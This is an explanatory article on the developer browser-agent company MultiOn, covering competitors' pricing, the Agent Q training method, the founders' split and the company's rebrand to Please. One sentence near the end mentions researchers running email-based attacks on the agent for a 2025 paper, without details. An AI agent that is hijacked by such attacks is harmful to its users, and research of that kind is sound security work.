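Browserbase, a startup, built its business around hosted browsers. Its browser is a copy of Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome, with monitoring and a live debugger. The company also makes Stagehand, an SDK with three AI commands called act, extract and observe. Act and extract closely resemble MultiOn's step and retrieve. Observe finds possible actions on a page without performing them, so a program can inspect a "buy" button before pressing it. Developers can mix these commands with conventional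 code. According to Browserbase, Stagehand also saves actions that worked, which makes repeated ones up to twice as fast and about 30% cheaper because the model doesn't have to generate them again.

Browser Use, another startup, sells hosted browsers and complete agents as separate products. Customers who buy the agents can choose from 19 models, including several from OpenAI and Anthropic. Browser Use's *Pricing* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 100 times the price of GPT-6 Luna for the same amount of text. A developer can try the cheaper model on a simple form and keep the expensive one for harder sites.

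Amazon's Nova Act is the closest to MultiOn's design. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, made it generally available on December 2, 2025, according to its *Build agents to automate production UI workflows with Amazon Nova Act (GA)* (2025). AWS combines its own model with the loop and the software that operates the browser and trains them together, which it says makes the agent more reliable.

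A Nova Act developer passes a task in plain English to a command called `act()`, which looks at the page and acts on it over several steps, much as MultiOn's browse did. AWS's *What is Amazon Nova Act?* recommends splitting longer jobs between several such commands and ordinary Python code, so the code can check the result of one part before starting the next. The agent can also pass a problem to a human supervisor.

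The companies charge for these services in quite different ways:

| Service | Parts included | What the customer pays for |
|---|---|---|
| MultiOn's Agent API, 2024 | Browser, loop and model | Each action, at $0.04 on the Basic plan |
| AWS's Nova Act | Model, loop and browser-control software, with monitoring | Each hour an agent works, at $4.75 |
| Browser Use's agents | Browser, loop and a choice of models | Browser time at $0.06 an hour, plus web traffic and model use |
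| Browserbase | Browser and monitoring, with agents and models available | A plan at $0, $20 or $99, then any use above its monthly allowance |
| Cloudflare's *Pricing* | Browser | $0.09 an hour after the first ten hours each month, on a paid plan |

### What happened to the price of an action

MultiOn estimated that buying a book on Amazon cost $0.20 on Basic. Browser Use says its customers typically pay about $0.04 for an agent to find an item, choose the options and reach the checkout, including the browser, traffic and model. The comparison is rough because MultiOn's figure was an illustration that included the purchase, while Browser Use's came from real runs in November 2026. Models had also become much cheaper in the two years between the estimates.

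Browser Use keeps an older version of its API that charges by the step, as MultiOn did. In September 2026, its listed prices started at $0.006 a step, plus $0.01 per task. A 20-step task would cost $0.13 at those prices, compared with $0.80 on MultiOn's Basic plan. For newer work, Browser Use recommends a version that charges for the text the model reads and writes.

The same price list also gives an idea of what the loop is worth by itself. Customers who bring their own account with a model provider pay Browser Use an extra fee for running the agent, equal to a fifth of the model's published price. In 2024, MultiOn's founders had presented the difficulty of building this software as a main reason to buy their agent. Two years later, developers willing to run the software themselves could use Browser Use's competent open-source version for free.

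Under hourly billing, a slow website raises the customer's bill even if the agent makes no mistakes. At Nova Act's rate, the $0.20 that MultiOn estimated for a book pays for about two and a half minutes of work. SiliconANGLE reported that Amazon hoped the hourly rate would make costs more predictable. AWS doesn't charge for time the agent spends waiting for a person, but a failed task still uses paid time, as it used paid actions at MultiOn.

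Getting past websites' barriers to bots also costs money. Browser Use charges $5 per gigabyte for proxies that send traffic through home internet addresses, the same kind MultiOn offered. In its example, 100 hours of browser time cost $6, and less than a gigabyte of traffic adds $4.50. As another way past these barriers, Browserbase advertises partnerships with Cloudflare and the identification company Fingerprint that help websites recognize its customers' agents.

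Logins also remained a concern. Garg told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution in July 2023 that MultiOn was building a connection to the password manager 1Password. In December 2025, Amazon, whose Alexa Fund had invested in MultiOn, named 1Password as a launch partner for Nova Act.

MultiOn was not necessarily wrong to sell the parts together. Nova Act does so too, and Browserbase now presents itself as "One platform, not 5+ vendors". Browserbase's *Browser agents* even begins with the argument MultiOn used in 2024, that most of the web has no API. But customers of Browserbase and Browser Use can buy a part separately and see what it costs. MultiOn's developers could do neither, so they had little way to cut the bill except by giving the agent less work.

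### Agent Q

MultiOn tried to improve its agent with Agent Q, a research method announced in August 2024 that let a web agent get better by practicing on a site. The experiments used Llama 3, Meta's openly available language model, to make bookings on the restaurant site OpenTable.

The method combined three techniques, which MultiOn described in a blog post. Using Monte Carlo tree search (a way of exploring many sequences of moves, best known from game-playing programs), the agent tried different actions from the same page. It tried promising routes more often while still testing others. For example, one route might start by choosing a date and another by searching for the restaurant's name.

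This kind of practice produces a clear result only at the end, when the agent has either made the booking or failed. A failed attempt may still contain nine good clicks and one bad one, so the researchers also used an AI model to evaluate the agent's choices at each step, which MultiOn called self-critique. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains the agent on pairs of choices to make it more likely to pick the better one, so it could learn from its failures as well as its successes.

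Before this training, Llama 3 completed 18.6% of the booking tasks. After a day of collecting its own practice data, it completed 81.7%. When the trained agent could also use search during the booking, its success rate rose to 95.4%, cutting failures from about 18 in 100 bookings to fewer than 5.

MultiOn's August newsletter wrongly called the result a "440% improvement". The new success rate of 81.7% is about 440% *of* the old one, so the increase is about 340%, the figure in MultiOn's blog post. The newsletter was right that this took one day, but it left out both success rates, so readers could not have known that the starting model failed four times out of five.

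The results on OpenTable are impressive, but they don't show how well the Agent API worked. The researchers tested the trained agent on the same site where it had practiced. If a developer had sent MultiOn's agent to an unfamiliar insurance form, it would not have had that practice. MultiOn also did not say that the agent behind the API used the new method.

Searching during a task would also have been awkward to price per action, since exploring more routes takes more actions. It is risky, too, on sites where mistakes such as sending the wrong email can't be undone.

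MultiOn said Agent Q would reach developers and consumers "later this year" and invited them to join a waitlist. A June 2026 copy of its documentation still describes the product as "Agent V1 Beta" and says support for Agent Q will come in Agent 2.0. There is no good evidence that developers ever received Agent Q.

### The founders part

Shaya announced the company's change of direction in a letter at the end of 2024. Garg had decided to leave "to explore new things". Shaya wrote that the market for AI agents had become "crowded", with companies of every size launching their own, and that MultiOn would now be "purely consumer-focused". It would take a new name within two months.

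MultiOn's launch announcement from the spring carries the heading *EOY Team and Business Updates*, which belongs to this letter. A website fault probably copied it to the announcement and to the Agent Q post.

By then, the change had been under way for some time. MultiOn listed five people it had hired over the previous few months: a strategist who had advised YouTube and Airbnb in their early days, a marketing executive, a designer from Pinterest, an engineering leader from Snap and Meta, and an AI researcher from Microsoft. A company planning to expand its developer business would have had less use for the first three. Shaya didn't mention the Agent API in the letter or tell its customers what would happen to it.

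Shaya presented the consumer focus as a natural next stage, built on what MultiOn had learned about how people use agents. Garg described the same year differently in the Cerebral Valley interview a few weeks later, saying that MultiOn's work in 2024 had been "very much about developer APIs" and a lot of projects for businesses.

MultiOn's launches for developers that spring and summer fit Garg's description better. But both founders had something to promote. Shaya was reassuring investors and partners about a change of plan, and Garg was explaining how his next company would differ from his last.

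Garg didn't say in the interview why he had left, but he had doubts about the business MultiOn had been in. He said many companies were selling general tools for building agents, but their "economic viability" was unclear and there were few well-established uses. Reliability was also still a problem. Getting an agent from 95% to 99% was the most expensive part of the work, he said, and he called even OpenAI's Operator, a browsing agent for consumers, "more of a toy".

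Shaya pointed to competition and Garg to weak economics, and the two are hard to separate, because if many firms sell a similar agent, none of them can charge much for it. The later fall in prices supports both explanations, at least for the loop. It doesn't prove that the whole market was bad, since Browserbase and Browser Use were still selling to developers in late 2026, though their price lists don't show whether they make money.

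The consumer market was competitive too. In June 2025, Yutori, a startup run by former Meta researchers, launched a free service that watches websites for things like discounts or open tennis courts. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-Meta AI leaders debut an agent that scours the web for you*, reported that Yutori had raised $15 million and had no plans to charge yet. Later that year OpenAI, which had hundreds of millions of users, released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser whose built-in agent offered much the same thing as MultiOn's extension had in 2023.

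### Which company is MultiOn now?

MultiOn became Please, an app for planning and organizing. YesPress' *The Man Who Made the AI Say "Please"*, an admiring profile of Shaya, dates the new name to January 2025. Shaya said the name changed partly because people kept mispronouncing "MultiOn" and partly because it sounded like a tool for developers, while "Please" suited a product for anyone.

The profile isn't reliable on every point. It puts MultiOn's staff at 33 around January 2024, when Garg counted six full-time employees. But there is separate evidence for the renaming. Apple's App Store lists the maker of *Please* as Please Platforms, Inc., of Palo Alto, with a contact email address at MultiOn's old domain.

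Please helps people turn notes into plans, share them and book restaurants or order food. Users can also pay for help from a person. Product Hunt's *Please* (2025), a launch notice from December 18, says that "human professionals" complete tasks on demand. YesPress dates the iPhone release to February 2026, so the notice may have come before the app was widely available. The company had previously sold software that could click through a booking form, and it now offered a human to make the booking. Neither listing mentions an API for developers.

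Some directories mistakenly say that MultiOn became AGI, Inc., Garg's new business. Onepoint's *MultiOn (MultiOn)*, for example, describes the company as "MultiOn, now AGI, Inc." The mistake is understandable because Labenz introduced Garg in the 2023 podcast as the founder of "the AGI company Inc, also known as MultiOn". Garg replied that he had been surprised to find the name available and that the company wasn't actively using it. He thought they might use it later, perhaps for a nonprofit.

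Garg called AGI, Inc. a spin-out, and some of MultiOn's founding team joined him there. They seem to have brought the research with them. In *Agent Q*, a lesson from a 2025 DeepLearning.AI course made with AGI, Inc., the instructor presents the method as the work of "our research team". But the company Shaya ran continued under another name, so AGI, Inc. is best described as a separate company with people and ideas from MultiOn. Neither founder has said whether it also received any of MultiOn's software, or whether MultiOn's investors got a share.

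Garg's new company first released REAL Bench, a set of copies of popular websites for testing agents, and an open-source SDK for building and testing them. It later sold its own API too, despite Garg's doubts about the economics. A profile of AGI, Inc., apparently compiled by software, lists a price of $0.02 a step, half of MultiOn's Basic rate.

### Does the Agent API still work?

The platform probably no longer operates, though MultiOn doesn't appear to have announced a closing date. The last entry in MultiOn's release notes for developers is from June 18, 2024, and concerns new documentation. The promised Agent 2.0 never appeared in the notes.

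The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who found the service offline when they tried to run their email attacks for their 2025 paper, though that could have been a temporary outage. The DeepLearning.AI lesson in which the agent signs up for a newsletter seems to belong to the same 2025 course as the lesson on Agent Q. If so, the API was probably still running around the start of that year, though the recording may be older than the course.

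The documentation, including instructions for getting started, was still online in mid-2026. This is weak evidence that the service still worked, because a company can leave web pages up long after it has switched off the servers they describe. NeuronFeed reports that MultiOn had only a handful of employees in early 2026 and that developer activity had slowed, but it doesn't indicate whether it tried the API. A successful API call would be much better evidence, but no public record of one from 2026 is known.
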